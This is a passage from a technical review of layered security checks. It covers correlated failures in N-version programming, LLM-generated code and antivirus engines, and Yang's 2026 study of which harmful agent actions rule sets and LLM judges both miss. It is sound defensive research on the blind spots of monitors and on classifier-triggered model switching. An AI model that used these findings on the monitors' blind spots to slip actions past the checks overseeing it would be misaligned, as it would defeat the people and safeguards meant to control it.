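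Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 127 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. Eight programs failed together on two inputs. The shared faults appeared in programs by students from both universities, so shared teaching is not an obvious explanation.

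Some of these faults came from shared misunderstandings. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. Others overlooked one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. This mistake made one program fail 231 times, including all 37 times that it made another program fail.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students persistently criticised the experiment. They argued that it measured a casual classroom process, with a short program and too little testing, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment, they removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair was identical.

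Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, pointed out that their programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, a lower rate than in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They added that a NASA study of 20 programs, which used a development method close to the one their critics preferred, also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. Their most useful answer was that programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, and a vote fails either way, so counting identical faults is the wrong test. Similarly, in a security stack, a command still runs if a rule set misses it because of its spelling and an LLM judge misses it because of a reassuring context.

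The criticism about scale is harder to dismiss, since one short program can't represent all software. But Knight and Leveson had claimed only that independence failed for this problem. They had also said that N-version programming might still be worth using, and their figures support this. Groups of three programs failed on 0.004% of inputs on average, far less often than single programs.

In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, van der Meulen and Revilla (2008) examined difficulty more closely using a much larger collection of 36,123 programs written to one specification. They studied pairs in which only one program has to be correct, an arrangement closer to a security stack than majority voting is. They found that pairs written in different programming languages worked better.

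### The test with language models

LLMs have made it easy to produce many versions of a program, so researchers have returned to the question. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the missile experiment with the original specification, again using 200 acceptance tests and a million random inputs. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 per million inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of all possible groups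 of three never failed.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a far broader study in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, using 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five programming languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem. For each pair of programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected if each program's failures were spread randomly across the tests. On ordinary tests, 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected, compared with 72% on edge cases such as the largest permitted input.

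Nogueira and colleagues then simulated majority votes. A single program was fully correct 88% of the time on average, a group of three 90% and a group of five 91%. The gains for groups of three and five were 0.43 and 0.44 of what independent failures would have produced. The most reliable pairing of models reached 97%, slightly below the 98% of its better member alone. That can't happen in a security stack, where an attack is stopped if any one check catches it.

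The comparison treats all tests as equally hard, so a test that nearly every program fails counts as correlation between those programs. Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge this and separated ordinary tests from edge cases to reduce the effect, but tests within each group still differ in difficulty. The totals therefore establish that the programs fail together without showing why.

Their comparison of models is more informative. Groups of five programs from the same model achieved only 0.24 of the gain possible if their failures were independent, while groups that mixed models achieved 0.44. In groups of three, each of the twelve models did better when combined with other models than with more of its own programs. Mixed and unmixed groups faced the same problems, so hard tests alone probably don't explain the difference. Some of the overlap in failures seems to come from weaknesses particular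 to each model. Changing the programming language made a smaller difference, and changing the prompt made very little.

Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 faulty programs. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying mistake. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, without examining how the grid's contents were arranged. Programs with little overlap in their failures on one set of tests may therefore still share a fault that would cause more joint failures on another set.

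The models in this experiment were far from the strongest available in 2026, and writing a program is a different task from judging an attack. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) connects the two tasks by applying the covariance formula to one model that writes code and another that reviews it. If both come from the same family, the second may treat the flaws that the first tends to write as normal code. Ghanem expects conventional analysers to avoid this problem for the types of flaw they cover, which would favour mixed stacks. The paper presents its wider claim about models that build, defend and attack software as a hypothesis.

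### Comparing checks on equally hard attacks

To find out how much of the overlap in missed attacks comes from difficulty, a tester can group the attacks by difficulty and compare the two checks within each group. The difficulty score has to come from a source other than the two checks. A convenient way to get one is to run a panel of other checks on the same attacks and count how many miss each attack.

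Within each group of similar scores, independence predicts this many joint misses:

(A's misses in the group × B's misses in the group) / number of attacks in the group

Adding up the expected joint misses across the groups gives the total that difficulty alone would produce. Suppose three other checks score the 1,000 attacks from the earlier two-by-two table for the invented checks A and B. We call an attack hard if at least two of the three miss it.

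| | Attacks | A misses | B misses | Joint misses predicted | Joint misses observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 150 | 75 | 90 | 45 | 52 |
| Easy | 850 | 25 | 60 | 1.8 | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 150 | 46.8 | 60 |

Without the groups, independence predicted 15 joint misses, 45 fewer than the observed count. Difficulty as measured by this panel accounts for about 32 of those 45 (71%) and leaves 13 unexplained. The odds ratio falls from 13.5 for the whole table to 2.9 when we pool the two groups with the Mantel–Haenszel method, a standard way to average odds ratios across groups.

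The score must leave out both A and B, because otherwise the grouping itself creates a false relationship between them. In the extreme case where A and B are the only checks in the score, the attacks with a score of 1 are the 130 that exactly one of them missed, so that group contains no joint misses. The formula predicts about 28 joint misses there and 60 among the attacks with a score of 2, for a total of 88. The observed total is 60, which would make A and B look much better than independent, although they overlap heavily. Including only one of the two causes a milder error of the same kind. A tester who compares every pair in a set of seven checks therefore needs 21 scores, each made from the five checks outside the pair.

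### Why the panel changes the answer

A panel measures what is hard for the checks in it. Suppose A, B and the panel's three members are all LLM judges. If LLMs have trouble with a certain type of attack, the panel will score it as hard, and the method will attribute A and B's joint misses on it to difficulty. But a rule set might catch that type of attack every time, in which case the joint misses come from a weakness that all five judges share.

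Now suppose that three rule sets replace the panel, while A's and B's verdicts stay the same. The rule sets also classify 150 attacks as hard, but mostly different ones. A misses 30 of these and B misses 40. The predicted number of joint misses is 8 among the hard attacks and about 9 among the rest, so difficulty accounts for only 2 of the 45 extra joint misses, down from 32.

Both results are valid because they answer different questions. The first suggests that replacing B with another LLM judge like those in the panel would remove little of the overlap. The second shows that most of the attacks A and B both miss are not hard for rule sets, so a rule set might well catch them. For a pair made up of a rule set and an LLM judge, it makes sense to use a panel with both kinds of check, then repeat the calculation with each kind alone. If the results differ a lot, a single percentage for "the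 share due to difficulty" would be misleading.

Even a well-chosen panel leaves some difficulty unmeasured, because three checks give only four possible scores and attacks with the same score can still differ in difficulty. In the railway experiment, Littlewood and colleagues sorted the 16 faults into two classes and treated all faults in a class as equally hard, which lowered the predicted joint miss rate for two code checkers from 24.4% to 20.7%. Someone who observed the higher rate in real pairs could have mistaken the difference for a shared weakness. For the same reason, the 13 joint misses left over in the example do not prove that A and B share a weakness. A bigger panel allows finer groups, but each group then contains fewer joint misses and gives a less precise result.

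An attack that isn't hard in itself can also get a high score if the panel lacks the information needed to detect it. For example, the whole panel will miss a harmful package if its members see only the installation command, but they might easily catch it if they were given the code.

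## Agent actions: rules and LLM judges on the same cases

Yang's October 2026 paper is the most direct test of whether rules and LLM judges miss the same attacks. It compares one rule set with four LLM judges on 1,119 agent actions, such as shell commands and database queries. The number of harmful actions missed by both the rules and any one judge was about what we would expect if their misses were independent. For any two judges, the number missed by both was at least three times what independence predicts. This contrast held in several repeats with other versions of the judges. However, the rules did far worse on kinds of action outside the area they cover.

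### The actions and the checks

The actions come from three collections. The *tuning collection* has 300 actions that were used to develop AgentTrust's rules. The *patched collection* has 630 actions, which the project's developers wrote after freezing a version of the rules. Yang explained in May 2026 that whenever one of these actions exposed a missing rule, the developers added the rule and kept the action in the test. Both collections were therefore used to write or revise the rules. The *unfamiliar collection* has 189 actions, many of them involving cloud services, build systems and databases, which the default rules do not target.

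Of the 1,119 actions, 560 are labelled harmful enough to block, 379 harmless and 180 deserving only a warning. Misses are counted only among those 560, of which 129 are in the tuning collection, 344 in the patched collection and 87 in the unfamiliar collection. All the actions existed before the test, and nobody changed them in response to a verdict, so the results don't apply to an attacker who adapts to the checks.

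The rule set has 174 rules, each matching a text pattern. The judges are OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Opus 4.8 answered in place of Opus 5 on half of the harmful actions. Each judge read the action with its description hidden, rated five kinds of risk and gave a verdict of allow, warn, block or review. The GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an earlier run, for which neither the date nor the exact model version was recorded.

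Some of these models were recent when Yang's paper appeared. The Next Web's *Claude Opus 5 matches Fable on coding at half the price* dates Sonnet 5 to the end of June 2026 and Opus 5 to 24 July. But Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* already lists Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, which the test did not include.

A check misses an action if it returns "allow" or "warn". A "review" verdict is a catch in the *lenient count* and a miss in the *strict count*.

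| Check | Missed, lenient count | Missed, strict count |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 13.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 10.5% | 13.6% |
| Opus 5 (partly 4.8) | 10.5% | 10.9% |
| Sonnet 5 | 17.0% | 19.1% |

### What the pairs missed together

Opus and Haiku each missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions on the lenient count, and the rules missed 75. Opus and the rules missed seven of the same actions, close to the eight or so expected if they failed independently. Opus and Haiku missed 29 of the same actions, compared with about six expected. Haiku alone is more accurate than the rules alone, but pairing it with Opus lets through about four times as many harmful actions as pairing the rules with Opus.

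Haiku missed 11% of all harmful actions but 49% of those Opus missed. The rules missed 13% of all harmful actions and 12% of those Opus missed, so they worked about as well on Opus's failures as on harmful actions overall.

The other pairs follow the same pattern. The next table uses the strict count, and its second column is the two miss rates multiplied together, times the 560 actions.

| Pair | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses observed | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
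|---|---|---|---|
| Rules + GPT-5.5 | 7.7 | 10 | 1.88 |
| Rules + Haiku | 10.6 | 14 | 1.86 |
| Rules + Opus | 8.5 | 7 | 2.09 |
| Rules + Sonnet | 14.9 | 14 | 2.03 |
| GPT-5.5 + Haiku | 7.5 | 31 | 1.34 |
| GPT-5.5 + Opus | 6.0 | 27 | 1.34 |
| GPT-5.5 + Sonnet | 10.5 | 32 | 1.44 |
| Haiku + Opus | 8.3 | 35 | 1.32 |
| Haiku + Sonnet | 14.5 | 52 | 1.30 |
| Opus + Sonnet | 11.7 | 53 | 1.22 |

A rule set and a judge together were equivalent to between 1.86 and 2.09 independent checks, and two judges to between 1.22 and 1.44. With complete overlap, the rule-judge pairs would have scored 1.01 to 1.09 and the two-judge pairs 1.02 to 1.17. The rule-judge pairs were therefore 86% to 110% of the way from complete overlap to independence, and the two-judge pairs 8% to 33%. On the lenient count, the rule-judge pairs were equivalent to 1.80 to 2.13 independent checks and the two-judge pairs to 1.21 to 1.57.

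The correlations also fall into two separate bands. On the strict count, φ ranged from −0.03 to 0.05 (median 0.01) for the four pairs of the rules and a judge, and from 0.33 to 0.60 (median 0.43) for the six pairs of judges. On the lenient count, the ranges were −0.04 to 0.04 and 0.15 to 0.60. Unequal miss rates don't explain the gap, because it remains after dividing each φ by its ceiling. On both counts, all six correlations between judges were statistically significant, and none of the four between the rules and a judge was.

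Adding more judges did not make up for the overlap. On the strict count, all four judges together missed 19 harmful actions, more than the rules combined with any single judge. On the lenient count, the four judges missed only five, because GPT-5.5 sent many of the remaining actions to a human. Only the rules combined with GPT-5.5 missed fewer.

The rules' and judges' false alarms also had little overlap, which is a disadvantage when the two are combined. The rules flagged 17 of the 246 harmless actions in the patched and unfamiliar collections, and each of the four judges flagged at most one of those 17. Adding one of these judges to the rules therefore adds nearly all of the judge's false alarms to the existing ones.

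### A judge from a third vendor

The pairs that included GPT-5.5 looked somewhat more independent than the pairs of Anthropic models, especially on the lenient count, where they scored 1.40 to 1.57 layers against 1.21 to 1.32. Judges from different companies may have different blind spots, but the gap could also reflect GPT-5.5's unusual tendency to return "review" or the batch size, since it judged 90 actions at a time and the Anthropic models judged ten.

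To separate these explanations, Yang ran a fifth judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on the 431 harmful actions in the patched and unfamiliar collections. It judged one action per request, and the log recorded which model answered each one. On the strict count, DeepSeek's φ with each of the other four judges was between 0.40 and 0.50, and each pair was worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, about the same as a pair of Anthropic models. DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 were worth only 1.26 layers, although they come from different companies and Yang collected their verdicts in unrelated ways. DeepSeek and the rules had a φ of 0.06 and were worth 1.83 layers.

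Yang withdrew a draft conclusion that judges from different vendors recover some independence. The DeepSeek results also make the main contrast more convincing, because it no longer depends on three models from one company and a fourth with poor records.

DeepSeek behaved differently on false alarms, sharing six of its 17 with the rules. All six were harmless actions that resembled data theft or network probing. Six cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, but they suggest that a judge can share errors with rules on harmless inputs without sharing them on attacks.

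### How firmly the data support independence

The four rule pairs differ clearly from the six judge pairs when all 560 harmful actions are in one table. On the strict count, the bootstrap intervals for the number of layers did not overlap in any of the 24 comparisons between a rule pair and a judge pair. The wider exact intervals overlapped in two comparisons on the strict count and ten on the lenient count.

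The evidence is weaker within any one collection. In the tuning collection, the rules and a judge never missed the same action, so the data give only a lower bound of 1.39 to 1.56 layers, depending on the judge. In the patched collection, the rule pairs counted as 1.66 to 1.82 layers and the judge pairs as 1.24 to 1.46. In the unfamiliar collection, the ranges were 1.75 to 2.05 for the rule pairs and 1.26 to 1.62 for the judge pairs. The rule pairs scored higher every time, but nearly all the uncertainty intervals overlapped.

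Combining the collections also probably makes the rules and judges look more independent than they are on a single type of action. On the lenient count, the median φ between the rules and a judge was 0.09 in the patched collection and 0.10 in the unfamiliar one, but close to zero in the combined data. The odds ratios are also lower in the combined data, where they range from 0.72 to 2.19. They range from 1.74 to 3.96 when actions are compared only within their own collection, although none of these higher ratios is statistically significant.

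A likely reason is that the two kinds of check did worse on different collections. In Yang's June 2026 report, the rules missed 6.1% of harmful actions in the patched collection and 52.9% in the unfamiliar one, while Opus 4.8 missed 9.9% and 4.6%. Mixing collections on which the checks have opposite strengths lowers the overall correlation, as a negative covariance of difficulty does in Littlewood and Miller's formula. An agent that performs both kinds of task does benefit from this, but for an agent whose work resembles the patched collection, 1.66 to 1.82 layers is a better guide than the combined figure.

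The equivalence tests leave a similar doubt, since no pair of a rule set and a judge met the main criterion on the lenient count. On the strict count, the interval for the odds ratio between the rules and Sonnet was 0.51 to 1.59, within the required limits of 0.5 and 2, but the result was no longer significant after a correction for testing four pairs. Yang took the limits from outside the study, but had already seen odds ratios from an earlier set of verdicts before choosing them. Independence therefore remains unproven, and most of the odds ratios are uncertain by a factor of two or more.

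### What each check adds to three judges

Developers usually report a check's accuracy when it is tested alone. Yang examined whether this accuracy predicts what the check adds to an existing stack. Yang formed four stacks of three judges by leaving out each of the four judges in turn. For each stack, Yang took the harmful actions that all three judges missed and counted how many a new check would catch.

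On the strict count, the four stacks missed 19, 22, 25 and 32 actions, or 98 in total. Adding the fourth judge caught 22 of the 98, and adding the rules caught 86. The rules caught more even though, when tested alone, they missed slightly more harmful actions (13.9%) than the judges did on average (13.3%).

The total of 86 counts some actions several times, because an action that all four judges missed appears in every stack. The rules caught 35 of the 41 distinct actions that at least three judges missed. Adding the rules to all four judges reduced missed actions from 19 to two.

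The second comparison added a pack of rules for cloud services. The pack lowered the miss rate of the rules alone from 13.9% to 11.1%, a relative improvement of 20%. The test was fair because the pack's author had worked from other collections. But with the improved rules, the three-judge stacks caught the same 86 actions as before. Nearly all the improvement occurred in the unfamiliar collection, where all four judges had already caught every action that the pack newly caught.

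The pack would still help someone who runs rules without a judge. Yang reported in June that it reduced misses in the unfamiliar collection from 52.9% to 33.3% without adding false alarms.

Adding the pack also made the rules look less independent. In the unfamiliar collection, the layer counts for the rule pairs fell from between 1.75 and 2.05 to between 1.56 and 1.88, although the pairs still missed the same number of actions together. The counts fell because the rules now missed fewer actions in total, so fewer joint misses would be expected if the checks were independent. A falling layer count therefore doesn't always mean that a stack has become less safe.

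At the other extreme, Yang tested a list of 50 text patterns that missed 85.7% of harmful actions but still caught nine of the 98. In Yang's May tests, the list had produced no false alarms on the tuning and patched collections, so even a very weak check can be worth keeping if it rarely raises false alarms. The list's results also refuted another of Yang's draft conclusions, that the least accurate check adds the most.

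Yang suggests that how much coverage a new check adds depends both on whether it uses a different method and on how well it handles the kind of action being checked. If so, an LLM judge with poor accuracy should add almost nothing to a stack of good LLM judges. Yang had no such judge to test, and four examples are too few to show how much each factor matters.

The advantage of the rules over a fourth judge also varied with the judges and the scoring. On the lenient count, the rules caught 31 missed actions and the fourth judge caught 21, but 22 of those 31 came from the one stack without GPT-5.5. In an earlier set of verdicts from older Anthropic models, the rules caught 68 against the fourth judge's 21 on the strict count, but 20 against 22 on the lenient count. For a team with human reviewers, another judge might therefore add as much as the rules.

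### Actions the rules were not built for

The rules missed 46 of the 87 harmful actions in the unfamiliar collection because those actions fell in an area that the default rules don't cover. No attacker was trying to evade the rules.

These misses largely cancelled out the advantage of pairing a judge with rules instead of a second judge. In the patched collection, Yang compared rule-plus-judge pairs with pairs of judges in 12 ways, and on the strict count the rule pairs missed significantly fewer actions every time. In the unfamiliar collection, the rule pairs were ahead in only one of the 12 comparisons. Yang had planned to make "rules plus a judge beat two judges" a headline result but withdrew it for this reason. The rules' failures were about as independent of the judges' failures as before, but the rules missed too many actions for that independence to help much.

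All three collections came from the project that built the rules, so Yang also ran the checks on actions from another team. *RedCode*, a set of tests for coding agents, contains short risky programs. According to *RedCode* (2024), its developers wrote initial examples in Python, expanded them with AI assistance and used LLMs to translate them into Bash, a language for shell commands. Yang used 598 of the Bash programs and treated them all as actions that should be blocked. The LLM judges were Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

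Every check missed most of the 558 programs that all three judges assessed. The rules missed 77% on the strict count, and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. The rule pairs were 43% to 49% of the way from complete overlap to independence, compared with 11% to 19% for the judge pairs. The rule pairs were still more independent, but only about half as independent as they had been on Yang's own actions. Even complete independence would not have given good protection, since the rules and the best judge would both still have missed the same 46% of the programs.

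Shared difficulty seems to account for most of the overlap between the rules' misses and the judges' misses on these programs. On the lenient count, it explained 76% to 91% of the extra joint misses for pairs of the rules and a judge, compared with 58% to 69% for pairs of judges. After Yang adjusted for difficulty on the strict count, the judges still tended to miss the same programs, but of the three pairs that included the rules, only the one with Opus kept a significant association.

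The labels may also have contributed to the correlation. *RedCode* tests whether an agent will run risky code, not whether a check should block it, and a judge that only warned about a program counted as missing it. If some of the programs deserve no more than a warning, sensible checks would all "miss" them, which would appear as correlation. The collection also has no harmless programs, so it can't show whether a stricter setting would have caught the missed programs without blocking too many harmless ones.

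### How much of the judges' overlap is difficulty

Yang estimated how much of the judges' overlap comes from difficulty by scoring each harmful action with checks outside the pair, as in the earlier example of checks A and B.

| Checks used to score difficulty | Share due to difficulty, lenient count | Share due to difficulty, strict count |
|---|---|---|
| The other two judges | 53.9% | 61.8% |
| The other two judges and the rules | 31.8% | 48.1% |

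The verdicts being explained are the same in both rows. The estimate falls when the rules are added to the panel because rules and judges mostly miss different actions, so the combined score explains the verdicts less well. The intervals extend about seven to eleven percentage points either side of each estimate, too narrow to account for the difference between the two rows on the lenient count.

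An early draft presented 47% as the minimum share due to difficulty. Yang withdrew this figure after finding that the calculation included verdicts from a judge that could read the descriptions. The final paper gives only the range, from 31.8% to 61.8%.

As with A and B, the remainder doesn't prove a shared weakness. Yang tested one possible shared weakness, that disguised commands defeat several judges at once. The judges were less likely to miss disguised commands together than other actions of similar difficulty. However, under the narrower of two definitions of disguise, the comparison relied on at most three joint misses, so it could have detected only a very strong effect.

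### Five conclusions that depended on "review"

GPT-5.5 returned "review" on 47 harmful actions, the other judges on two to 17, and the rules on three. The table shows which five of Yang's conclusions changed with the scoring.

| Result | If "review" is a catch | If "review" is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| φ between GPT-5.5 and the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
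| Harmful actions GPT-5.5 adds to the three Anthropic judges | 21 | 13 |
| Layers for pairs that include GPT-5.5 | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Comparisons in which rules plus a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Yang describes all five changes as reversals, but some are closer to changes of degree. For example, GPT-5.5 still adds 13 actions on the strict count. The first two changes are more serious, because they turn the most accurate and least correlated judge into an ordinary one. In every row, the lenient count is more favourable than the strict one, either to GPT-5.5 or to pairs of judges compared with pairs that include the rules.

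Which count is correct depends on the system. The strict count applies if nobody is available to review an action and the system lets it run anyway. If a reviewer is available, the lenient count is closer to the truth, but it is fully accurate only if the reviewer recognises every harmful action. Yang had no data on human reviewers and could not estimate how many harmful actions they would catch.

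### When the judge changes during the test

According to Yang's log, Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches that should have gone to Opus 5. It judged 79% of the harmful actions in the unfamiliar collection, 50% in the patched collection and 32% in the tuning collection. Any difference in the "Opus" results between these collections could therefore be due to the different mix of models.

Yang draws no conclusion about the cause, but Anthropic's safety classifiers are a plausible one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* states that requests these classifiers flag in Claude Code and two other products go to Opus 4.8 by default. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* adds that the classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files, and look for certain kinds of offensive cybersecurity work. A collection of harmful commands might well trigger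 them.

The explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because Anthropic says that users see a notice when the model changes, whereas Yang found a refusal before only 12 of the 50 batches, and in 36 the version field was the only sign of a change. Anthropic says in its guide for developers using another model, Fable 5, that after one switch, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the replacement without the usual marker. This may explain the missing notices, but it is unknown whether anything similar happened in Yang's test.

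If harmful-looking content does trigger the switch, one model would assess more of the attacks and another more of the harmless actions. The miss rate and false alarm rate reported under a single judge's name would then partly describe different models. *Fallbacks*, a documentation page from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a testing tool that makes this easier to notice by recording which model produced each answer.

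Before collecting the verdicts, Yang had planned to base the main analysis on whichever version of Opus answered the most batches. That would have removed 281 of the 560 harmful actions, so Yang kept all 560 in the main analysis and also reported the two versions separately. On the lenient count, φ between the rules and Opus was 0.05 for the actions that Opus 5 judged and −0.07 for those that Opus 4.8 judged, so the switch between versions doesn't seem to explain the lack of correlation with the rules.

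Yang then repeated the whole test with fixed versions of the Anthropic models: Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet's results changed the most. Sonnet 5 had missed 95 harmful actions on the lenient count and flagged four of the 379 harmless ones, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 and flagged 76. Part of that difference came from the test conditions, because an earlier run recorded as Sonnet 4.6 had missed 38 and flagged six.

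The correlations were much more stable. On the strict count, the rule pairs counted as 1.88 to 2.18 layers in the repeated test and the judge pairs as 1.20 to 1.37, close to the original ranges. Someone building a similar stack could expect a rule and a judge to overlap less than two judges do, but would have to measure the miss rates again, even for a model that Yang had already tested.

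## Malware: antivirus engines, static classifiers and LLM-read behaviour reports

We have more evidence for malware than for agent actions, but it is less direct than Yang's. Researchers have run dozens of antivirus engines on the same files and counted the files that many engines missed, but those engines were all conventional checks. Trident, a 2026 system that adds an LLM, catches more malware than a conventional classifier alone, but its developers don't report how many files both the LLM and the classifier missed. The LLM and the classifier also read different information about each file, so any difference in what they miss may come from the data rather than the LLM.

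### Antivirus engines compared with each other

The early studies relied on VirusTotal, a service that runs many vendors' engines on any file a user submits. In *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines*, Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues (2009) tested 32 engines on 1,599 Windows malware files that attackers had sent to honeypots (decoy computers) between February and August 2008. They submitted each file every day for about a month and counted each daily submission as a separate test. VirusTotal ran only the signature-based part of each product, so the miss rates don't describe the full products.

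The best engine missed 0.027% of its tests, while six engines missed more than 10%. Of the 496 possible pairs, 163 had a lower joint miss rate than the best single engine, and 91 of those missed nothing. Half of the pairs made from the 14 strongest engines missed nothing, whereas 14 of the 15 pairs made from the six weakest still missed more than 10%. In some pairs, one engine caught every file the other caught, so adding the second engine did not improve detection.

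Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Diversity for Security*, removed the six weakest engines and looked at larger sets, counting malware as detected if any engine in the set detected it. Cukier, Gashi and colleagues (2013), in *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?*, repeated the analysis on 922 files from August 2012, keeping 35 of the 42 engines they started with.

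| | 2008 malware | 2012 malware |
|---|---|---|
| Engines compared | 26 | 35 |
| Pairs that missed nothing | 25% | under 12% |
| Sets of three that missed nothing | 52% | under 24% |
| Set size at which most sets missed nothing | 3 | 6 |
| Set size at which 90% of sets missed nothing | 6 | 15 |
| Most engines that missed the same file on the same day | 14 | 31 |

The 2012 results look worse even though the best engines had improved and missed only about one test in 20,000. One file that is very hard to detect is enough to explain most of this. If 31 of 35 engines miss a file, so do 465 of the 595 possible pairs, or 78%. A random set then needs six engines for a better than even chance of catching that file and 15 for a 90% chance, the same numbers that Cukier and colleagues found for the whole collection. The share of sets that miss nothing therefore mainly reflects the hardest file and is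 a poor measure of how much two engines' misses usually overlap.

Bishop and colleagues also found in 2011 that the share of engine sets with at least one miss fell faster and faster as they added engines, and they hoped to use the curve to predict how large sets would perform from tests of small ones. Part of the acceleration comes from the same arithmetic, because the engines are chosen from a limited pool. If 14 of 26 engines miss a file, the first engine chosen has a 14 in 26 chance of missing it. If it does, the second has a 13 in 25 chance of missing it too, and if the first 14 all miss it, the fifteenth is certain to catch it.

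These engines clearly did not fail independently. In a later report on the 2008 data, *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2012) calculated how often each file escaped detection, averaged over engines and days. For the ten best engines, at least three quarters of the files never escaped, but the hardest ones escaped at least half of the time. None of the ten had a miss rate above 0.32%. If ten engines with that miss rate were independent, five or more of them would miss the same file on the same day about once in 12 billion tests, and each engine was tested fewer than 50,000 times.

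Even so, the average pair of engines missed only about a tenth as much as the average single engine. If their misses had been independent, the average pair would have missed less than a twentieth as much, since the average engine missed less than 5%.

The overlap has several plausible causes besides the difficulty of the files. VirusTotal passes poorly detected files to all the vendors, so engines may learn about a new threat from the same source. Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, mention that some engines copy one another. Malware developers also test their files against public scanners before releasing them, which would increase the share of released files that many engines miss.

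Neither collection included harmless files, so the studies can't show how many false alarms the larger sets would raise. The 2008 collection was also less varied than its size suggests. About two thirds of its files (1,054) had appeared only once and were probably copies of malware that changes its content each time it spreads. Gashi and colleagues sorted these files into just 81 families.

Requiring a majority of engines to agree can limit false alarms, but it loses much of the benefit of combining them. In the 2008 data, 52% of sets of three engines missed nothing when one detection was enough, compared with 4.6% when two of the three had to agree. Trident also uses a majority vote, which makes its results harder to interpret.

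### How Trident works

In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) combined three ways of judging whether a Windows program is malicious. They used BODMAS, a public collection of malicious and harmless programs that first appeared up to September 2020. They trained everything on the first month of data, ending in September 2019, and tested it on the following twelve months, which imitates a product that is never updated after installation.

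The first part is a conventional classifier that examines the file without running it. It consists of *gradient-boosted decision trees*, a long series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of the previous ones. Its inputs are static features, such as how often each byte value occurs. Saul and colleagues set its threshold for a 0.1% false alarm rate on the second month of data.

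The other two parts need a behaviour report. A *sandbox*, an isolated computer, produces one by running the program and recording what it does, such as the files it creates, the settings it changes and the addresses it contacts. Saul and colleagues downloaded these reports from VirusTotal and removed any verdicts from other tools.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro then read the reports on the 4,307 malware files in the training month and wrote 13,998 rules for the suspicious behaviour it found. Saul and colleagues kept the 8,648 rules that worked reliably and matched none of the 7,006 harmless programs from the same month. Many of these rules described the same behaviour, so the researchers grouped them into about 2,400 clusters.

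If no rule matches a new program, the rules pass it as harmless. If more than six clusters match, they flag it as malware. The rules leave cases in between undecided, and in the version Saul and colleagues call "rules+LLM", Gemini reads the report and decides whether the program is malware.

Trident takes a vote among the classifier, the rules and Gemini's own reading of the report. Gemini votes only when the other two disagree. If the rules are uncertain and Gemini disagrees with the classifier, the classifier's score decides, with a lower threshold when Gemini flags malware. This tie-break settled 1.2% of cases.

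The next table gives *recall*, the share of malware that a check catches, so a recall of 93.6% means a miss rate of 6.4%. The figures are monthly averages.

| Check | What it reads | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | Static features | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| Decision trees, retrained every month | Static features | 95.8% | 0.08% |
| LLM-written rules alone | Behaviour report | 94.2% | 1.60% |
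| LLM-written rules with LLM | Behaviour report | 93.6% | 0.24% |
| Neurlux, a neural network | Behaviour report | 92.5% | 0.97% |
| Decision trees | Behaviour report | 91.3% | 2.51% |
| Logistic regression | Behaviour report | 89.0% | 3.19% |
| Trident | Both | 96.4% | 0.03% |

The rules count as conventional checks even though a model wrote them. Gemini gives a verdict only on programs that match a few rules, and it can only clear programs that the rules alone would have flagged. Its review cut false alarms from 1.60% to 0.24% but raised misses from 5.8% to 6.4%. The LLM therefore contributed to recall mainly by writing the rules in advance.

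Used alone, Gemini raised too many false alarms. Saul and colleagues gave it behaviour reports on 500 malicious and 500 harmless programs, and it caught 96.2% of the malware but also flagged 8.8% of the harmless programs. It flagged one legitimate program partly because the program changed the computer's proxy settings. When Gemini wrote a rule based on this behaviour, the rule matched 2.3% of the harmless programs in the training month. Testing a rule on known harmless programs reveals such mistakes before the rule is used, which isn't possible when the model judges each file afresh.

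### The check for memorised malware

Gemini 3's training data runs to January 2025, so it may include BODMAS files or descriptions of them. To check whether this affected the results, Saul and colleagues used nearly 5,000 malware files from 520 families that first appeared in 2026. A closely related model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote rules from 4,307 of the files. The rules caught 93.9% of the remaining 589, almost the same as the 94.2% on BODMAS.

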